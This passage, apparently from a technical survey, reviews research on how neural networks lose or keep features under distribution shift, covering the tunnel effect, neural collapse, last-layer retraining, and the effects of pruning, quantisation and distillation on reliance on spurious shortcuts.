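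*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examined methods that discourage a network from relying on parts of an image that people have marked as irrelevant. For four of these methods, accuracy varied with weight decay but not with the proportion of images that had these masks, which suggests that weight decay accounted for much of the robustness credited to the masks. Another method was unaffected by weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

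## When compression discards features that a new setting needs

Weight decay can remove features that a later task needs. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its representation to recognise the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset. Slight weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

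A classifier has little need to preserve differences within a class. In the bracket factory, a model that sorts brackets into sound and defective can treat cracks and bent edges alike. This does no harm until the engineers want to know which defect each bracket has.

That request changes the labels themselves, while a change of lamps changes only how the labels relate to the lighting. Much of the evidence on compression across layers comes from experiments with new classes, which do not directly measure reliance on shortcuts.

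### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers that discard features. They trained image classifiers, froze them and attached a linear probe to each layer. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, which they call the extractor, until it nearly matched the full network's accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the representation.

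The table shows the first layer at which a probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, which is taken as the start of the tunnel. The layer for a 98% threshold is in brackets. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with ten classes, and VGG-19 is an older convolutional network.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 (5) | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 (7) | 8 (8) | 7 (7) |
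| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 (29) | 29 (30) | 17 (17) |

The boundary is not always sharp. In the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, switching between the two thresholds moves it by nine layers. In the fully connected network, the tunnel began at layer 4 at every depth, so adding layers only made the tunnel longer.

The researchers measured compression by numerical rank, the number of directions in which a layer's vectors have at least a thousandth of the variance they have in the direction where they vary most. This rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10, in the fully connected network and VGG-19, but stayed higher in the ResNet. The deeper layers of VGG-19 lost most of their rank within the first 75 training steps.

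The researchers then trained new probes on the CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell in the tunnel along with the rank, and in most experiments probes on the last layer before the tunnel were the most accurate. They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed them with CIFAR-10. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and began to lose accuracy at an earlier layer.

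These results show that a linear probe recovers less information about new classes from the later layers, but the information may still be there. The rank excludes directions with less than a thousandth of the largest variance, yet a direction just below that cutoff still has a standard deviation about 3% of the largest.

### Which networks have tunnels

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the effect is, using 64 networks and eight datasets for each. They divided probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier by accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer scores 70% and the last one 56%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average, and only four retained at least 95%.

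The table shows the average share retained in paired comparisons.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing two early pooling layers from VGG networks | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Reducing a VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Replacing a ResNet-34 with an 11-layer VGG network | 62.8% | 87.2% |

The researchers use the last comparison to show the effect of fewer parameters per training image, but the two networks also differ in design and depth.

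More classes also greatly weakened the tunnel, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Adding images without adding classes had little effect. Increasing the image size from 32 to 64 pixels did not significantly change the share retained, while 128 and 224 pixels improved it slightly. The choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer mattered least.

Networks trained on CIFAR always had a tunnel. Most of the eight widely used encoders trained on the full ImageNet-1K had none, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and can take up the whole network.

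Removing the tunnel does not always help either. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, and tried to recover its accuracy on the first five by retraining a classifier. They reached 74.4% with the extractor alone and 56.1% with the tunnel included. In a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and 224-pixel images, Harun and colleagues got the opposite result, with 52.5% for the extractor alone and 57.2% with the tunnel.

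### Neural collapse

The tunnel resembles neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- The vectors of each class concentrate around their class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean and as far apart from each other as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three class means form an equilateral triangle.
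- The weights of the last layer align with the class means.
- The classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

K class means arranged in this way span K − 1 dimensions, so a rank close to the number of classes suggests collapse. In VGG-19, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the classes contracted and their centres moved apart as images passed through the tunnel.

Collapse also has a benefit. Tight clusters make it easier to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. To get this benefit without losing features, Harun and colleagues divided the network into an encoder, meant to keep varied features, and a projector with fixed weights that encourage collapse. They added a loss term to the encoder:

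−average of log(distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour)

The term grows without limit as vectors approach each other, so it pushes the encoder to keep even similar images apart.

They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. In a VGG-17, the error on new classes was 41.9% with a probe on the encoder and 66.4% with a probe on the projector, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary network. The share of unfamiliar images that the network classified as familiar fell from 94.9% to 65.1%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The error on new classes fell less in a ResNet-18 (from 49.4% to 47.7%) and hardly changed in a small vision transformer.

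The extra loss term only partly explains the VGG-17 result. The method also uses group normalisation, which rescales each image's activations independently of the other images in the batch. When batch normalisation was used instead, the error on new classes was 52.0%.

### Intermediate layers of language models

Language models also tend to have more useful representations before the final layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task, such as predicting the next word.

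Their measure of compression is an entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. If the vectors spread equally over 100 directions, S is ln 100, or about 4.6. If they all lie along one, S is zero.

In models that predict the next word, compression was strongest around the middle, close to the layers that often worked best. In the image classifiers with tunnels, the most compressed layers came at the end and transferred badly. A layer's usefulness for a new task therefore depends on what it discards as well as how much it compresses.

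Other work supports the advantage of intermediate layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of how language models' representations compare with brain activity, cites tests of four encoder–decoder models in which improvements never peaked in the final layer. But *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of layers use very different measures, including probe accuracy, similarity between layers and curvature, so their results are hard to compare.

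### Intermediate layers when the labels stay the same

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested intermediate layers on shifts that leave the labels unchanged. They froze existing networks, trained a linear classifier on each layer and chose the best intermediate layer using validation data from the shifted distribution. The table shows that layer's advantage over the last layer, in percentage points, when the classifiers also had plenty of shifted data to train on. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious features.

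| Test set | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA, worst group | +6.3 | – |

On CelebA, an intermediate layer was about 20 points better even when the classifiers were trained only on the original training distribution. Uselis and Oh call this "zero-shot", but they used shifted examples to choose the layer. The results show that late layers can lose useful features under a same-label shift too, although the vision transformers lost little.

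### Retraining the last layer

Under a same-label shift, the layer just before the classifier often still encodes the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fit only a new classifier, using a small dataset with balanced groups. They call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

Suppose the factory's model has one coordinate for cracks (+1 if present, −1 if absent) and one for the lamp (+1 for yellow, −1 for white). If the last layer gives cracks a weight of 1 and the lamp a weight of 3, a cracked bracket in white light scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the model classifies it as sound. In balanced photographs, the lamp does not help predict the label, so giving it weight would not make a new last layer trained on them more accurate. With a lamp weight of zero, the same bracket scores +1, and the model classifies it as cracked.

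For the benchmarks, they took balanced samples from the validation data, averaged the weights of ten fits and used an L1 penalty to drop irrelevant features. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | ERM: average | DFR: average | ERM: worst group | DFR: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 94.2 | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 91.3 | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
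| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 87.2 | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matched group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation data.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used images that each contained a digit and a car or truck, with the vehicle as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, they could not decode the vehicle accurately. Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced a ResNet-50's preference for texture. On images where shape and texture conflicted, fitting a new last layer to ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles raised the share of answers based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%.

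### The data that retraining needs

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse explained this. If training examples collapse to class means dominated by the majority groups, a classifier fitted to them will be biased. Held-out examples do not collapse, so they might support a better classifier.

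The experiments did not support this. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on any of the four benchmarks. Retraining helped when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, but did not improve on ERM when the balance was the same.

Two methods that do not weight examples by group label still balance the groups indirectly. The first gives each class equal total weight. In CelebA, blond women make up 14% of the images and blond men 1%, so raising the blond class from 15% to 50% of the total weight also raises the share of blond men from 1% to 3.3%. The second, automatic feature reweighting, adjusts for class size and also multiplies each held-out example's weight by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one from the same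 class with p = 0.95. This gives more weight to examples where the shortcut fails, provided the held-out data contains some.

### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail because its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using an invertible network, whose full output determines the input exactly. Only some of the output values, one per class, determine the prediction.

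The researchers took those values from one image and all the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first image. This worked even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy on ordinary images was similar to that of a ResNet-18, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

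An invertible network discards nothing, so the failure lies in what the prediction uses. A classifier trained only on the unused values did even better than the network's own classifier. The information about the label Y splits into two parts:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z_used) + I(Y;Z_unused | Z_used)

Once the features the network uses determine the label, the second part is zero. Cross-entropy then provides no incentive to use another feature, even one that would also determine the label. A minimal sufficient representation would discard that redundant feature.

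Jacobsen and colleagues tested the effect of a shift by adding a pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no training errors, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture in training and a random one in testing, and the error rate was 87.8%.

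The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused values, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes label information into the values that determine the prediction. In the invertible network, the error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The paper's larger headline improvements, of up to 38 points, are relative to a ResNet, so they also include the effect of changing the architecture.

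Training a model to ignore small changes can worsen excessive invariance, where the model misses changes that alter the true label. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist all changes up to a fixed size were more likely than ordinary ones to miss such changes.

### Collecting more features than training requires

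In the factory, a dark line and a distorted outline might both reveal every crack. If a new camera blurred the line but left the outline visible, a model that had learned only the line would fail.

Zhang and Bottou therefore argue for representations with more features than the training task needs. They trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their representations. A linear classifier for the species in iNaturalist 2018 was 37.9% accurate using one network's representation, 46.6% using four and 49.7% using ten. Size alone does not explain the gain. A single network four times as wide had more parameters than the ten combined and matched their ImageNet accuracy to within 0.1 points, but it reached only 38.7% on the species.

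The approach also helped when the labels stayed the same. In tumour detection on tissue from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 66.6% with ordinary training to 76.5% with the joined representations of 20 networks. The standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ordinary training figure averages only five runs, which varied widely.

Different random seeds are not enough if every network learns the same shortcut, as they probably would with the factory's lamp. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) force later networks to learn new features. After training the first network, they divide the examples into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong. They then train the next network to minimise the larger of its losses on the two groups. After several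 rounds, they train one representation to reproduce the predictions of all the networks.

On the original Coloured MNIST, a first network that predicts from colour is right on 85% of the pooled training images. When the images are split by whether this network was right, colour is 100% accurate in one group and 0% in the other, while shape is 75% accurate in both. The second network therefore does best by using shape.

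The final representation contains both features, so another method is needed to select between them. One such method, vREx, trains a model to do equally well in all training environments. It scored 70.3% in the test environment when it started from this representation and 53.1% when it started from random weights. A network trained on shape alone scored 72.1%. Starting vREx from an ordinary pretrained network gave 69.3%, but the methods tested were sensitive to the length of pretraining, and too much could lower their scores by more than 20 points.

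### When to keep a feature and when to erase it

When future tasks are unknown, keeping a feature and changing its weight is safer than removing it, provided that someone can collect balanced data for the new setting. If a factory's inspection model still encodes cracks after the lamps are changed, the engineers may need only a small set of new photographs to refit its last layer, and they can undo the refit later. If training has removed the details of cracks, they have to retrain more of the network.

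Erasing a spurious feature can damage a core feature that is correlated with it. Suppose the engineers use the original photographs to fit a linear model that predicts each coordinate from the lamp, then subtract its predictions. The correlation between cracks and lamp is 0.88, so a coordinate that records cracks would keep only 1 − 0.88², or about 23%, of its variance. Balanced photographs would avoid this problem, but the engineers could use those photographs to refit the last layer without erasing anything.

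Erasing a property makes more sense when no foreseeable task needs it and engineers can vary it independently of the label. JPEG settings are an example, and the adversarial layer that suppressed their traces lowered recognition accuracy by only about one point.

Discarding a spurious feature also makes sense when other people will train classifiers on the representation using biased data, because those classifiers could learn the shortcut again. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on Coloured MNIST. They started six methods designed for distribution shift from a network that relied only on shape, and further training on the original images shifted the network back towards relying on colour.

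## Pruned, quantised and distilled networks

Engineers usually shrink a network to save memory and time, not to change which features it uses. The smaller network's accuracy on ordinary test data may hardly change, but in several experiments it did much worse on rare examples or relied more on a shortcut. In other experiments, it handled corrupted images better than the original network.

### Three ways to shrink a network

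The most common form of pruning, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, gradually during training or at the end, often with more training afterwards. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or attention heads. Retraining large language models takes a lot of compute, so some methods avoid it, as *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes. Wanda runs sample text through the model, multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of its input, and removes the weights with the smallest results. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

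Quantisation rounds a network's weights and often the values passed between its layers. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible levels. Engineers can round a finished network or continue training with the rounding in place, so that the network adapts to it.

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", typically by minimising the KL divergence between the teacher's output probabilities and the student's.

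Pruning a network's weights does not necessarily reduce the information its representation keeps about the input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If pruning removes 99.9% of them and leaves one weight connecting each output to a different input, the output still contains the whole input. Even a layer that uses all million weights can reduce the input to a single number, if every output is a multiple of the same sum of the inputs. Rounding the representation does limit its information, but the limit can be high. A vector of 768 coordinates at 8 bits each can hold 6,144 bits, more than 400 times the number needed to tell the factory's 10,000 photographs apart.

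### Rare examples and noisy images

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several levels of magnitude pruning. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, and an image as affected if the compressed networks' most common prediction differed from the uncompressed networks' most common prediction.

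| Compression | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Affected images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The 16-bit row is a useful baseline. Rounding to 16 bits barely altered accuracy, but about 2,000 images still changed prediction. At the 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Compared with these figures, the effect of 8-bit rounding is small and that of 90% pruning is large.

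The images affected by pruning were already difficult for uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. People who inspected affected and unaffected images found a wrong or inadequate label in 20% of the affected ones and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required distinguishing similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore on images without a clear right answer. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) also found that the CelebA images affected by pruning disproportionately had attributes that were rare in the training data.

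*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) attributes the greater loss of accuracy in some groups to their larger gradients and their closeness to the decision boundary. With two classes, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 99%, so small random changes to the output raise the average loss about 25 times as much for an uncertain example as for a confident one.

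Pruning also made networks more sensitive to corruption. The accuracy of 90% pruned networks was 5% lower than that of unpruned networks on clean images, 8% lower on images with altered brightness, and 40% lower on images with shot noise, which resembles the grain in low-light photographs. A general loss of accuracy therefore explains most of the drop under brightness changes, but not most of the drop under shot noise.

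### Why lottery tickets gave a different result

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the choice of pruning method caused pruned networks' losses of robustness. They applied six methods to five types of network, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Type of method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with no pruning |
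|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prune during training, or prune afterwards and fine-tune | Lower, especially after heavy pruning |
| Rewinding | Train, prune, return the weights or learning rate to an earlier value, and train again | Moderately higher |
| Pruning at initialisation | Leave the random weights untrained and learn which to keep | Often much higher, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy |

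Rewinding comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could match its accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) found that such subnetworks in text models do not completely overfit to the type of text used to find them.

All six methods removed the same proportions of weights, so the number removed can't explain why some helped and others hurt. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and adds further rounds of training, which may account for part of its gain, but extra training can't explain the gains of networks with untrained weights. Robustness and prunability can also share a cause, such as the high learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues tested.

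The conflict with the results of Hooker and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because they used gradual magnitude pruning, a traditional method that also reduced robustness in this paper. The paper's best result, 92.75% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, came from an ensemble of pruned networks trained with data augmentation, so it does not show the effect of pruning alone. The corruptions were also nuisances, so the paper did not test whether the networks relied on shortcuts.

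### Pruned text classifiers

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested compressed BERT models on HANS, where a model that always follows the word-overlap rule scores 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 60% of weights pruned | 83.4% | 52.8% |
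| 28 of 144 attention heads pruned (three versions) | 84.0–84.2% | 53.7–55.5% |
| DistilBERT (distilled, six layers) | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| Six-layer BERT pretrained without distillation | 81.6% | 52.2% |

Pruning 20% of the weights removed 44% of BERT's advantage over guessing on HANS, while its MultiNLI score rose slightly. The six-layer model without distillation did almost as badly as DistilBERT, which suggests that small size did more harm than distillation. Pruning did less harm in fact verification, where removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy on two shifted test sets by 2.0 and 1.2 points.

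*A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports instead that standard pruning slightly improved BERT's HANS score. Training length may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained their pruned models for longer than Du and colleagues, who trained every model for five passes through the data and noted that longer training can improve accuracy on shifted data. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also reports that longer training improved accuracy and reduced bias in CelebA networks.

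In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) showed how much the choice of what to remove can matter. They pruned one BERT model 12 times with different random seeds, each time removing half of its attention heads and feed-forward layers combined while trying to preserve its predictions. All 12 versions stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MultiNLI. But on one type of HANS pair (for example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran"), their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, MultiNLI accuracy was still 74–76%, but nearly every version failed on almost all the HANS types tested.

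Nine attention heads appeared in every version. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences, as the overlap shortcut requires. But removing such heads from the full model made it much worse on HANS. The model had learned to handle exceptions by adding heads that use the output of the shortcut heads, so the shortcut could not be removed on its own.

*Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) found that pruning large language models with Wanda or SparseGPT had little effect on performance below 60% sparsity, but that performance deteriorated badly from about 70%. Both methods use sample text to choose which weights to remove. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that the choice of text mattered more for SparseGPT than for Wanda, possibly because SparseGPT also uses the text to adjust the remaining weights. These tests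 measured general abilities, so they do not show whether pruned language models rely more on shortcuts.

### Finding a subnetwork that uses the core feature

Pruning can also be used to remove a shortcut. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained a network on coloured digits and then learned which weights to keep. The full network relied on colour, but they found a subnetwork that recognised the digits, using images from the test distribution in the search. Liu and colleagues similarly found almost unbiased subnetworks in an ordinary BERT model when they used shifted data to guide the search.

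These results do not prove that the original network had already learned the core feature, because choosing which weights to keep is a powerful form of training. It can produce an accurate network even when the weights are random and untrained. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned whole attention heads partly because pruning individual weights can make a model behave very differently from the original.

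A search that uses only biased data tends to keep the shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analysed a linear model with one core feature, which always equals the label, and many spurious features, each of which matches it with probability p. Their upper bound on the training error falls as this quantity rises:

k_core + (2p − 1) × Σ αᵢkᵢ

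Here k is the probability of keeping a weight, and αᵢ is the size of spurious weight i relative to the core weight. If p is 99%, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.98, so keeping a spurious weight lowers the bound almost as much as keeping a core weight of the same size. In balanced data, p is 50% and the factor is zero, so a penalty on the number of weights can remove the spurious ones.

Park and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to likely exceptions to the shortcut, which they identified from the mistakes of a network trained to exaggerate it. When 99.5% of training examples followed the shortcut, their method scored 93.41% on coloured digits, compared with 86.74% for the next best method.

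In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) removed neurons or filters without changing the remaining weights. To choose which ones to remove, they used labels for the spurious feature to balance the groups, and penalised information about that feature in the representation. On digits with coloured backgrounds, where colour matched the label in 99% of training images, accuracy on balanced test data rose from 88.9% to 96.1%. Without group balancing, it reached at most 91.9%. Magnitude pruning never improved on the full network.

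The search for a subnetwork also needs enough training examples that break the spurious pattern. On a version of CIFAR-10 where each class usually had its own type of image corruption, pruning raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of training images followed the pattern, but had no effect when 99.5% did (22.0% and 21.9%). Choosing the best subnetwork can also require validation data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when the researchers used such data, but only to 67.9% when they took the last subnetwork found.

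Other sources of information can replace exact labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues also used the predictions of a briefly trained network as stand-ins for the spurious feature in CelebA. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, averaged over the three best runs. In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian instead encourage a network to keep features that are useful in several training domains.

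### Lower precision

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language encoders, including CLIP. Among 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, robustness to artificial corruptions improved by a relative 8.9% on average, but robustness to natural shifts, such as sketches and difficult photographs, fell slightly. Excluding the versions that lost more accuracy makes quantisation look safer than it is on average.

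They measured reliance on shortcuts by comparing accuracy on animals in typical and unusual surroundings. A model that scores 80% in typical surroundings and 60% in unusual ones has a relative gap of (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. The table shows how many percentage points quantisation added to this gap when the values passed between layers were 8-bit.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
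|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding after training | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Training with rounding | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Training with rotation and rounding | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both results to rounding, which hides small variations. Suppose values range from −8 to 8. With 8 bits, the levels are 0.06 apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.02. With 4 bits, the levels are 1 apart and the error is about 0.3, which would obscure a feature that varies by only 0.1. Losing fine detail can make a model less sensitive to noise, but it can also remove subtle features of the animal and leave the more prominent background. Rotation mixes the coordinates before rounding, which reduces extreme values and allows smaller steps.

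Their measurements confirm that rounding damages the directions in which representations vary least, and that these directions become less useful for classifying images. The measurements do not show that the animals' core features lie in those directions, so the explanation for the greater reliance on backgrounds is plausible but untested.

*LoopQ* (2026) tested quantised robot-control models on tasks with altered lighting, camera positions and instructions. For two of the models, π0.5 and GR00T, general-purpose 4-bit methods made a significant difference in only 3 of 56 comparisons, about as many as would be expected by chance. But QuantVLA, a method designed for robot models, lowered success by 10.8 points when the camera moved and by 6.6 when the instructions changed. The effect of low precision on robustness can therefore vary between methods, even at similar numbers of bits.

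Some systems save computation by discarding parts of the image instead. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that CLIP ranks background patches above the bird in Waterbirds, so keeping only the highest-ranked patches could remove the bird, which is the core feature. In CelebA, the object ranks above the background, but the spurious feature is part of the face, so removing the background would not remove it.

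### What a student learns from its teacher

A student can learn a shortcut even from a teacher that does not use it. Suppose a teacher recognises every crack, and the engineers distil it using the original factory photographs. A student that relies only on the lamp will agree with the teacher on 95% of those photographs, so the teacher's outputs provide little more training signal for learning about cracks than the original labels did.

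Experiments confirm that distillation does not reliably transfer robustness from teacher to student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation generally weakened the effect of methods for reducing shortcut use, in both natural language inference and image classification. Better augmentation data, repeated distillation and starting the student from the teacher's weights all helped preserve that effect. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five earlier studies in which distillation harmed minority groups.

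Training a distilled network to match its teacher's internal layers as well as its outputs can make it more robust. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added handwritten digits to the training images so that the digits correlated with the label. SubDistill, a layer-matching method, stayed above 90% accuracy when half of the images had these digits, while other layer-matching methods lost up to 20 points. Methods that matched only the outputs were less stable. When every image had a digit, some methods fell almost to the 20% expected from guessing.

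Distillation has done better on shifts in topic, language or difficulty. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), pretraining language models with distillation lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 8.9% on out-of-distribution text and 4.3% on text like the training data. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models trained on English mathematics problems also improved on Chinese problems and on longer ones, mainly when student and teacher had the same origin.

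Distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning can be small, however. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions about charts. With 100 training questions, distillation beat fine-tuning by 3.0 points on one new set of charts, but with 300 the difference was 0.7 points and no longer clear. On a second set, the two methods did not clearly differ with either number. None of these three studies tested a shortcut that reverses in the new data, so their gains do not contradict the failures on spurious correlations.
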